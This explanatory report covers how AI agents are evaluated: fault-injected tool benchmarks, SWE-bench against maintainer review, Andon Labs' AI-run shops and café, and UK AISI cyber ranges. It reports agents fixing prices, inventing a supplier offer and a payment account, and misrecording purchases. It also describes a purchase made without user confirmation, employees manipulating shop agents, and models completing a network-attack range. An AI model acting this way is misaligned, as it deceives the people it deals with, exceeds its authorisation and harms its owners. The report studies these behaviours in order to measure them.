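The last column uses a benchmark closer to where Waymo drives. In the institute's data, human drivers in the same cities were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways. That rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so it is higher than a rate based on deaths, and a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it is safer. If a fleet had one fatal crash in 300 million miles, that would be enough to show it was safer than the second benchmark but not the first. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

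The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software because each version alone has too few crashes to compare. If an update introduces a fault, the millions of miles driven earlier won't reflect it, and every car may soon have it.

Since no test fleet of ordinary size could reach these distances, somebody has to allow driverless cars on the road before their death rate is known. Waymo cites a later RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument is sound if the cars are slightly safer at the start, which early test miles can barely show.

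The test mileage required by California's new rules is too low to show reliably whether a car has more injury crashes than a human driver. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy cars commercially. At the institute's human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver has a 93% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car that was five times as dangerous would still have a 69% chance. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars and the company's operations are safe, and it has to rely mostly on that argument when judging a new company.

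## Web and tool-using AI agents when the environment misbehaves

Testers can run an AI agent on the same task hundreds of times without endangering anyone, so they rarely have to judge it on as few trials as a missile interceptor gets. Realistic conditions are harder to obtain. Most tests take place in sandboxes where every tool works, every page loads and most requests are clear.

### What a typical sandbox leaves out

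In a typical test, engineers copy a website onto their own server and fill it with invented products, customers and orders. They give the agent a written task, such as cancelling a particular order, and tools for reading the page, clicking and typing. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the copied site is in the expected state, with the right order cancelled. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that used live websites, reports that WebArena, one of the best-known tests of this kind, has 812 tasks on five copied sites. Other sandboxes have no website. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent works as a customer-service assistant, looking up bookings and issuing refunds through a fixed set of tools, while another AI model plays the customer.

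Some designers simplify the environment further. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has agents fill gaps in a timetable, meal plan or travel itinerary, and every tool takes its answers from fixed files. Yang, Song and colleagues calculate that interaction with the environment takes up 34% of testing time in WebArena and 41% in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Fixed files remove most of that delay, so developers can test a model repeatedly during training. The files also never change, so any difference in results must come from the agent.

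An agent that works for a real user meets conditions that such sandboxes leave out:

| Missing from the sandbox | What can happen in use |
|---|---|
| Logins and checks for bots | The site asks for a code, or blocks the agent as a suspected robot |
| Pop-ups and new layouts | A banner covers the button, or the site shows different visitors different designs |
| Timeouts | A service is slow or unavailable |
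| Changed formats | A tool renames a field or starts giving prices in another currency |
| Wrong or missing data | Two sources disagree, or half a record is missing |
| Vague requests | The user leaves out a detail or misremembers it |

### Broken tools and bad data

Researchers have started putting these conditions back into tests. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks, most of which need about four tools, and gave each task one of five kinds of fault. They checked that each task could still be solved, for example by trying again or comparing sources. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

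| Fault | Example | Average success of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| The result has an unexpected form | A number arrives with a unit attached | 58% |
| The tool's documentation is out of date | The tool has renamed a field | 42% |
| The tool fails while running | A timeout | 33% |
| Sources conflict | Two tools return different dates | 32% |
| The agent's request is damaged on the way to the tool | A required detail goes missing | 26% |

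These scores don't measure how much the faults hurt performance, because the agents might have failed some of the tasks anyway. Tian and colleagues therefore also ran five models on the undamaged versions of 200 tasks. Success rates were roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher on those versions.

Most of that loss came from agents not recognising the fault. When an agent failed a task, the researchers told it what was wrong with the tools and let it try again, which raised scores by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without an explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. After a first failed call, the models most often called the same tool again, which can work after a timeout but not when the tool has renamed a field. In actual use, there may be nobody to notice the failure and explain it, so the higher scores measure the agent and a helper together.

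Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, used much simpler tasks with a single tool call each. Seven models averaged 97.9% under clean conditions. With light, medium and heavy faults, they averaged 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1%. The effect also depended on where the fault was:

| What the researchers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| The names and descriptions of the tools | 91.8% |
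| The user's request | 77.3% |
| How the tool ran, with timeouts or partial results | 68.8% |
| The data that the tool returned | 45.5% |

Agents did worst when data were missing, with an average success rate of 14.2%, but some of these tasks may have been impossible. A human annotator checked 60 of them and could at least partly recover the answer from the damaged data in all of the light cases, 70% of the medium cases and 35% of the heavy ones. The scoring still required the original answer, so an agent that correctly reported that the data were missing would have failed, even though that report would usually be better for a user than a guess.

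*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with deliberately harsh faults. The team took common types of fault from records of real use and had an AI model generate examples. They then adjusted that model's instructions so that the faults would harm the performance of one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. Across all 24 models tested, the faults lowered scores by an average of 20.8% of their original value. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% when the tools misbehaved and to 72% when the simulated customer did. Because they were chosen to exploit weaknesses, these faults resemble a deliberate attack more than chance failures, although they were fixed before testing began.

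### Why the drops differ so much

Princeton researchers found far less damage in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench. In one set of runs, they injected failures such as timeouts and login errors with a probability of 20%. In another, they renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models kept nearly all of their original success rate in both. The researchers note that they tried only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

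The type of fault does not fully explain the disagreement, since timeouts did a lot of damage in the two harsher studies that included them among longer tasks. How often faults occur probably matters more. Tian and colleagues put a fault in every task. By the weighted average described at the start, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks when its tools work and on 50% when one has a fault would score 50% in such a test but succeed on 88% of tasks at a company whose tools fail in one task in 20. The company therefore needs to record its tools' faults and how often they occur, and to test the agent with similar faults. Artificial faults are most useful for finding which failures an agent can't handle.

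Real user sessions are a better source of tasks, but a benchmark built from them may still not match the mix of tasks in everyday use. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 200 tasks from sessions on a commercial agent platform, including the user's files and earlier conversation. Of these tasks, 159 combine at least two kinds of work, such as finding information and then writing a document. The researchers added obstacles (missing software, network failures and distracting files). They also discarded simple sessions, which makes the test harder than everyday use, and removed ambiguous requests, which makes it easier.

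### Vague and misleading requests

The best way to measure the effect of one condition is to run the same tasks with and without it. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for parts of a 437-task test, using two models from 2025.

| Easier version → harder version | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the key information → it has to find it in files | 61.7% → 49.6% | 33.3% → 18.7% |
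| The agent receives the necessary tools → it has to find them | 53.6% → 46.8% | 33.3% → 26.9% |
| The request is accurate → it contains mistakes | 48.2% → 40.7% | 27.8% → 25.0% |

The second row measures how much a known target helps. An agent that starts with exactly the right tools already knows something about the form of the solution. The test in the third row simulates people who half-remember what they want, such as someone looking for an animated series who gets a detail of its monsters wrong. Gemini lost only 2.8 points there, which could be due to chance.

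In an older experiment with a similar result, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded requests, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through. Successes by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) to 141 of 160 (88.1%). The runs covered only 20 different tasks, so a few sensitive tasks could account for most of the difference. Both models in the study date from 2024, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

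Wording still matters for newer models. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models that coped well with broken tools did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. For example, a user might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models handled rewording modestly better, but models still differed widely. Testers who write every request in the same clear style will miss this weakness, although it takes little effort to test for.

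### Repeated attempts and pass^k

An agent may also succeed once and then fail when nothing has changed. The measure for this is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of k attempts. If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

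If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, its success rate is 80%. There are ten ways to choose three of those runs, and four of them contain only successes, so its pass^3 on that task is 40%. The testers then average pass^3 over all tasks.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a sandbox where agents operate an ordinary computer desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all three attempts for 61.2% of tasks.

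If every task had the same 70.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, Claude would have completed about 35% of the tasks three times in a row (0.702³). If it always succeeded on 70.2% of the tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts, would be 70.2%. The actual pass^3 is much closer to 70.2% than to 35%, so the failures cluster in particular tasks.

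When one attempt at a task succeeded, the other two also succeeded about 87% of the time (61.2 divided by 70.2). This is good news for a user whose task Claude can do, but it also means that testers cannot replace one run of 300 tasks with three runs of the same 100.

Occasional failures add up over repeated attempts. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, distinguishes between assistants whose output a person reviews and agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews an assistant's output can benefit from it even if it is right only 90% of the time, but when an agent mishandles a customer's refund, there may be no reviewer to catch the mistake.

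Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried cosmetic changes to the computer environment and, separately, clearer instructions. Each cell gives the success rate on single attempts, followed by the share of tasks completed three times running:

| Model | Original | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 73.1% / 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 56.1% / 41.6% | 68.1% / 57.6% |
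| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% | 55.5% / 38.2% |

Cosmetic changes that would not trouble a person caused only small drops in success rate. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and Kimi had no real drop. These figures somewhat understate the effect, because each set of three runs includes one in the original environment. If that run succeeded 70.2% of the time, Claude's other two averaged about 66%, which is still only four points lower.

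Clearer instructions made a bigger difference for GPT-5, which gained 10.5 points on single attempts. But the researchers wrote them using the grading scripts. Some of the original instructions had several reasonable interpretations, and the script accepted only one. An agent could therefore fail by doing something its user might have been happy with, and in those cases the test made it look worse than it was.

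Errors in a test can also distort its results. An earlier review found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong entries in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, every agent's accuracy rose significantly. The agents' confidence was also better justified, because the faulty key had marked some of their correct answers as wrong.

### Copied websites and live ones

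Testers can avoid artificial faults by sending agents to the real web, where sites already have awkward forms, changing layouts and defences against bots. Two tests of this kind differ in what they ask agents to do:

| Test | Websites | Tasks | Main type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 5 copied sites | 812 | A mixture of looking things up and making changes |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live sites | 300 | Looking things up |
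| ClawBench | 144 live sites | 153 | Ordering, booking, applying and filling in forms |

Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, tests agents on real pages but avoids most actions with consequences. ClawBench, by Zhang and colleagues, was designed to include those actions without placing real orders. A person first completed each task and identified the final message that the browser would send to the site. During the test, the agent uses the live site normally until software captures and blocks that message. Another AI model then judges the agent's work by comparing it with the person's.

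Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, at 33.3%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 at 26.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks were not solved by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but human reviewers gave it almost the same score, 34.6%, and raised GPT-5.4's only to 8.5%.

Claude's 33.3% is less than half of its 70.2% in OSWorld. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to live websites, because the tasks and the software around the model also differed. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same booking on a live site and on an exact copy. The causes of failure show more directly what copied sites leave out:

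- **Defences against bots.** Sites blocked agents or asked them to prove that they were human. Some agents kept retrying without success.
- **Giving up early.** GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs by itself and averaged only 13 actions per task, while most of the other models averaged more than 40.
- **Running out of time.** GLM-5, a Chinese model, reached the 30-minute limit in 69 runs.
- **Stopping at the last step.** Six of the eight models had many failures in which they reached the final confirmation but did not submit it.

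The last of these is not always a fault, because many users would want an agent to ask before it spends their money. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. ClawBench fails an agent that hesitates at the final button, which is right if the user has clearly authorised the order but harsh if a quick question would have settled whether to proceed.

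The live test may also be harder than ordinary use because each run starts with a fresh browser profile. A site may be less likely to flag an agent as suspicious when it works in its user's own browser, with an account already logged in. In other ways ClawBench is easier than ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone, a government identity check or a payment that they could not safely intercept.

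Realism also makes the test harder to repeat. Sites change from week to week and treat visitors from different regions differently, so a lower score next year might reflect a new website design instead of a worse agent. Claude's runs cost an average of $7.51 per task, and the researchers say such costs limited the number of repetitions. A copied site is still better for checking whether a fix has worked.

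Agents on live websites also face both passive obstacles and opponents that adapt. A slow connection, like bad weather, does not respond to the agent, but a site operator who wants to keep bots out can study how agents click and type, then change the site's defences. A success rate measured against those defences may therefore not last, even though the operator has nothing against the agent's user. Deliberate attempts to hijack an agent are a separate danger.

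### Whether newer models cope better

Comparing successive versions of the same model can show whether the gap between clean and faulty conditions has narrowed. Wang and colleagues tested two such pairs, both in modes that reason before answering. VitaBench, like τ²-bench, has the agent use tools and talk to a simulated user.

| Model | τ²-bench, clean → faulty tools | Share of score lost | VitaBench, clean → faulty tools | Share of score lost |
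|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% → 46% | 33% | 43% → 36% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% → 57% | 22% | 51% → 41% | 20% |
| GLM-4.5 | 70% → 49% | 30% | 47% → 35% | 26% |
| GLM-4.6 | 75% → 56% | 25% | 49% → 40% | 18% |

The newer version lost a smaller share of its score in three of the four comparisons. In the exception, Claude on VitaBench, the difference is small enough to be chance, as are some of the improvements. In all four, the newer version scored higher with faulty tools than its predecessor. A user who meets these faults would therefore be better off with the newer model, even where the gap between its scores with working and faulty tools has not closed.

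Rabanser and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion, that two years of rapid progress in accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability. They mean something different by reliability from the share of tasks completed. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Part of the consistency score depends on how often the agent succeeds at the same task. If that rate is p, the task receives (2p − 1)² points:

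| Successes in five attempts | Points for consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 |

An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five therefore loses almost two-thirds of its points, although most users would prefer the newer version. The measure suits people who need to predict what an agent will do, but it is less suited to showing whether agents have become more useful in bad conditions. Most models also scored close to the maximum for robustness to broken tools, which left little room for improvement.

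In the same study, recent models improved more clearly in other respects. They broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and their stated confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. Their remaining weaknesses are mostly in repeated attempts and reworded requests. The study includes models from as late as mid-2026. Most of the other experiments used older models, so current models would probably score higher on them.

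Developers can also train agents for bad conditions. Wang and colleagues suspect that models handle faults badly partly because their training data were so clean. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) supports this explanation. Agents trained with ambiguous requests and imperfect tools did better both on tests that included such problems and on standard tests that did not. The gains on the standard tests suggest that the agents learned more than how to recognise particular artificial faults. A test with kinds of fault that were absent from training would show how far the improvement extends.

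## AI agents scored by software and judged by people

A script that marks an agent's work is cheap to run and consistent, but people who have to use that work may reject it for reasons the script doesn't check. Researchers have measured this difference in software repair by asking programmers to review code that had passed automatic tests. Shopkeeping provides a rougher comparison, because the start-up Andon Labs tested agents in a simulated business and then gave them real ones to run.

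### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems ("issues") from 12 open-source software projects. For each issue, the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, have already merged a human-written fix into the code. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how the test works. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and should now pass. Pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix and should still pass, which helps to show that the patch hasn't broken something else.

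Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A fail-to-pass test might check that it gives 29 February as the day after 28 February 2028. A patch that fixes the crash only for 2028 would pass, and so would one that nobody else can read.

The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks are flawed.

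### METR's first comparison

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared test results with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. The human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to solve each one. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters.

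The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. METR's staff then examined 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge without changes.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function was wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| The agent had not written enough tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
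| Documentation was missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Four attempts is a very small sample, but passing the tests seems to have revealed little beyond whether the main function worked. But "none out of 15" makes the agent look less useful than it was. METR estimated that a person could finish the four passing patches in an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original work took. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards that many smaller programs don't need.

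In several other runs, the agent found the human solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR excluded those runs because the agent would have been working toward a known answer.

### What the maintainers accepted

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

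The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Most rejections seem to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to mergeable. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score an agent could reasonably reach. The agents' figures below are calculated from the gaps METR reports between the two kinds of judgement.

| | Human patches | Agents' patches, average of five models |
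|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 100% | About 58% |
| Accepted by the maintainers | 68% | About 23% |
| Accepted, as a share of the human rate | 100% | About 34% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Without the human patches as a control, a reader would have attributed the full gap of 35 percentage points to the agents, instead of 24.

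The control is imprecise because it included only 47 patches. Maintainers accepted 68% of them, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the agents' adjusted score between 43% and 29% respectively. Even 43% is well below 58%. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches because the code was already in their projects, which would exaggerate the gap. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

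Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, which are failures of ability that the automatic tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench does not try to measure. The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

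GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, is the newest model in the study, and METR warns that later models might do better or worse. The 24-point gap is therefore not a reliable estimate for a model released in late 2026. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when METR includes only the leading models.

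### Feedback and a second try

Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments, as had already happened with the human patches in the control. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. In the experiments with faulty tools, agents recovered much of their lost score once somebody told them what was wrong.

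Giving feedback takes the maintainer's time, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is worth using. Suppose that reviewing an agent's patch takes ten minutes and that 40% of patches are acceptable at once. The rest get a second ten-minute review, after which another 40% are acceptable and the maintainer has to solve the remaining 20% alone. If a problem takes an hour to solve by hand, the maintainer spends an average of 10 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes on it with the agent. If it takes 15 minutes by hand, the average with the agent is 19 minutes, so the maintainer would be faster without it. METR proposes a study that would measure the time to a finished patch directly.

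The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the results suggest that SWE-bench Verified overstates the quality of agents' work more often than it understates it.

### Longer and messier tasks

METR often expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long a person needs to do the task. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the SWE-bench tests and eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

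Real work differs from tests in more than length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also rated tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes that can't be undone, and the lack of automatic scoring. METR's test tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, but METR thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length. They improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seemed to delay success rather than prevent it.

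A shop has many of these features. Customers change their minds, and money spent on the wrong stock is gone.

### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of Andon Labs, simulates a simple vending machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones for a long time, and models that were good at short tasks often failed to do so.

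*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic then let the start-up try the idea in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

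The shop lost money, and some of the agent's mistakes were failures of ability. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the agent said it would keep the request in mind, though the six cans cost $15 online. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

The agent also lost money when customers bargained. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The cubes started as one employee's joke, but others wanted them too, and the agent bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

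The original Vending-Bench had no customers who tried to talk the agent into a bad deal, so even a perfect score could not have revealed this weakness. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. But the company's employees were more difficult than most shops' customers, since they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

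### Better tools and tired customers

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a much more successful business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had given the agent a web browser, customer records and the cost of each item. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was one of the most effective changes.

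A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic made these changes over the same months, so the results can't show how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic also acknowledges that employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which may explain part of the improvement. If adaptive opponents lose interest, a system's success rate can rise even when the system hasn't changed.

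Employees who kept trying still succeeded. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Neither mistake would have shown up as a loss in that week's accounts.

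Anthropic then gave the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people had not yet lost interest in it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

Six months later, about 25 journalists at Fortune had much less success tricking a newer agent. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that it refused to buy firearms or marijuana, even when an editor sent a forged letter on hotel paper. But it struggled with ordinary work. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods only just arrived in time. Resisting trickery and keeping track of orders need separate tests, because an agent can improve at one and still fail at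 the other.

### A store and a café in 2026

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that humans probably couldn't run the vending machines much better than the agents now did. He has an interest in saying so, since his company has begun to offer its software to other businesses. But the company was confident enough to move on to two harder businesses, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

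KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* gives the store's terms, and Slashdot relays the news site SFGate's account of a later visit. The Stockholm café's early figures come from AP (2026), and the most recent ones are in Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

| Business | Model | Starting money | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
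| Store, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude | $100,000 and a three-year lease | $60,000 left in September |
| Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Gemini, later GPT-5.5 | $21,000 | Under $5,000 left in May, after $5,700 in sales; still unprofitable in November |

The agents managed some difficult tasks. They advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff, and the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. But the store's agent wrongly predicted a profit within three months, which its founders had considered unlikely.

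Many of the errors came from the agents' lack of ability. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs says the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The agent also ordered thousands of rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Futurism reports that Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory for its ordering mistakes. The store's agent similarly forgot the lateness policy it had written when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

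The café's low profits are weaker evidence about the agent's ability than these errors. Much of the early spending went on one-off costs, and many new cafés with human managers lose money too. METR's study had 47 human patches for comparison, but nobody gave a human manager the same money, location and six months to run the café. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the agent's computing costs matched or exceeded its revenue. A better manager might have attracted more customers, or found that the location could not support a café.

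The store's staff also correct some of the agent's mistakes, so the store's results depend partly on them. The agent repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk, who calls the agent a "decent manager", sometimes ignores its instructions to check the back room because doing so would leave the shop floor unattended.

After a few months, Andon Labs replaced the café's Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5. Petersson (2026) reports in the conference talk *Vending-Bench* that Gemini had accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to exploit and seemed to be doing better. But Gemini had managed the café during its launch, when newspaper coverage brought unusual customers, so the two models operated under different conditions.

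GPT-5.5 may have been too firm when it refused a free item to someone who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers. Petersson thought the promotion might have been worth the cost. GPT-5.5 would have received full marks on a test that counted only resistance to bad deals. It also defended the café's opening hours by saying there had been no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time. Similarly, a test score can't show how a system performs under conditions the testers left out.

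### Profit as a score

Andon Labs has revised its simulation to include some of what went wrong in the real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and a score averaged over five runs. In Petersson's 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse, which Petersson attributes to Anthropic removing a part of the training that taught business skills. If so, a high score partly reflects practice at this kind of task and may not predict how well a model would run a café.

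Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good shopkeeper. Some agents in the simulation fixed prices with their rivals, and one made up a cheaper offer from another supplier to win a discount. These tactics can raise the score, but they might get a real owner sued. Unlike in the egg order, the agent was able to make money, and the score left out how it did so.

Running AI agents in real businesses can reveal such conduct, but it is a poor way to measure how often it happens. On one of Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations, a listener asked for a song associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. To find out how likely that was, the company copied the station's full history up to that moment and simulated what came next 25 times for each model, since it could not run hundreds of real stations. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude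 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but 25 refusals are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. These results cover only this one request.

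## Cyber ranges and prompt-injection tests with scripted opponents

An attack on a computer network can do much more harm than a customer who talks an AI shopkeeper into a 99% discount, and an AI agent may be the attacker or the target. Governments test how well agents can break into networks, and developers test how well their agents resist attempts to take control of them. In both kinds of test, the opponent often follows a script or does nothing.

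### A network without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, at first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable server. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute wanted something more realistic because most such challenges use a single operating system and only a few machines, and rarely include monitoring that might catch an intruder. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks and defences. Ghanem suspected that good ones are rare because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

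One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test skips the initial break-in.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. At 95% confidence, three out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from roughly 11% to 60%. (The stricter method used earlier for the missile tests gives 7% to 65%.)

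Later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from a test that AISI ran with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Attempts finished | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
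| Kimi K3, a Chinese model, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Best result reported by August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

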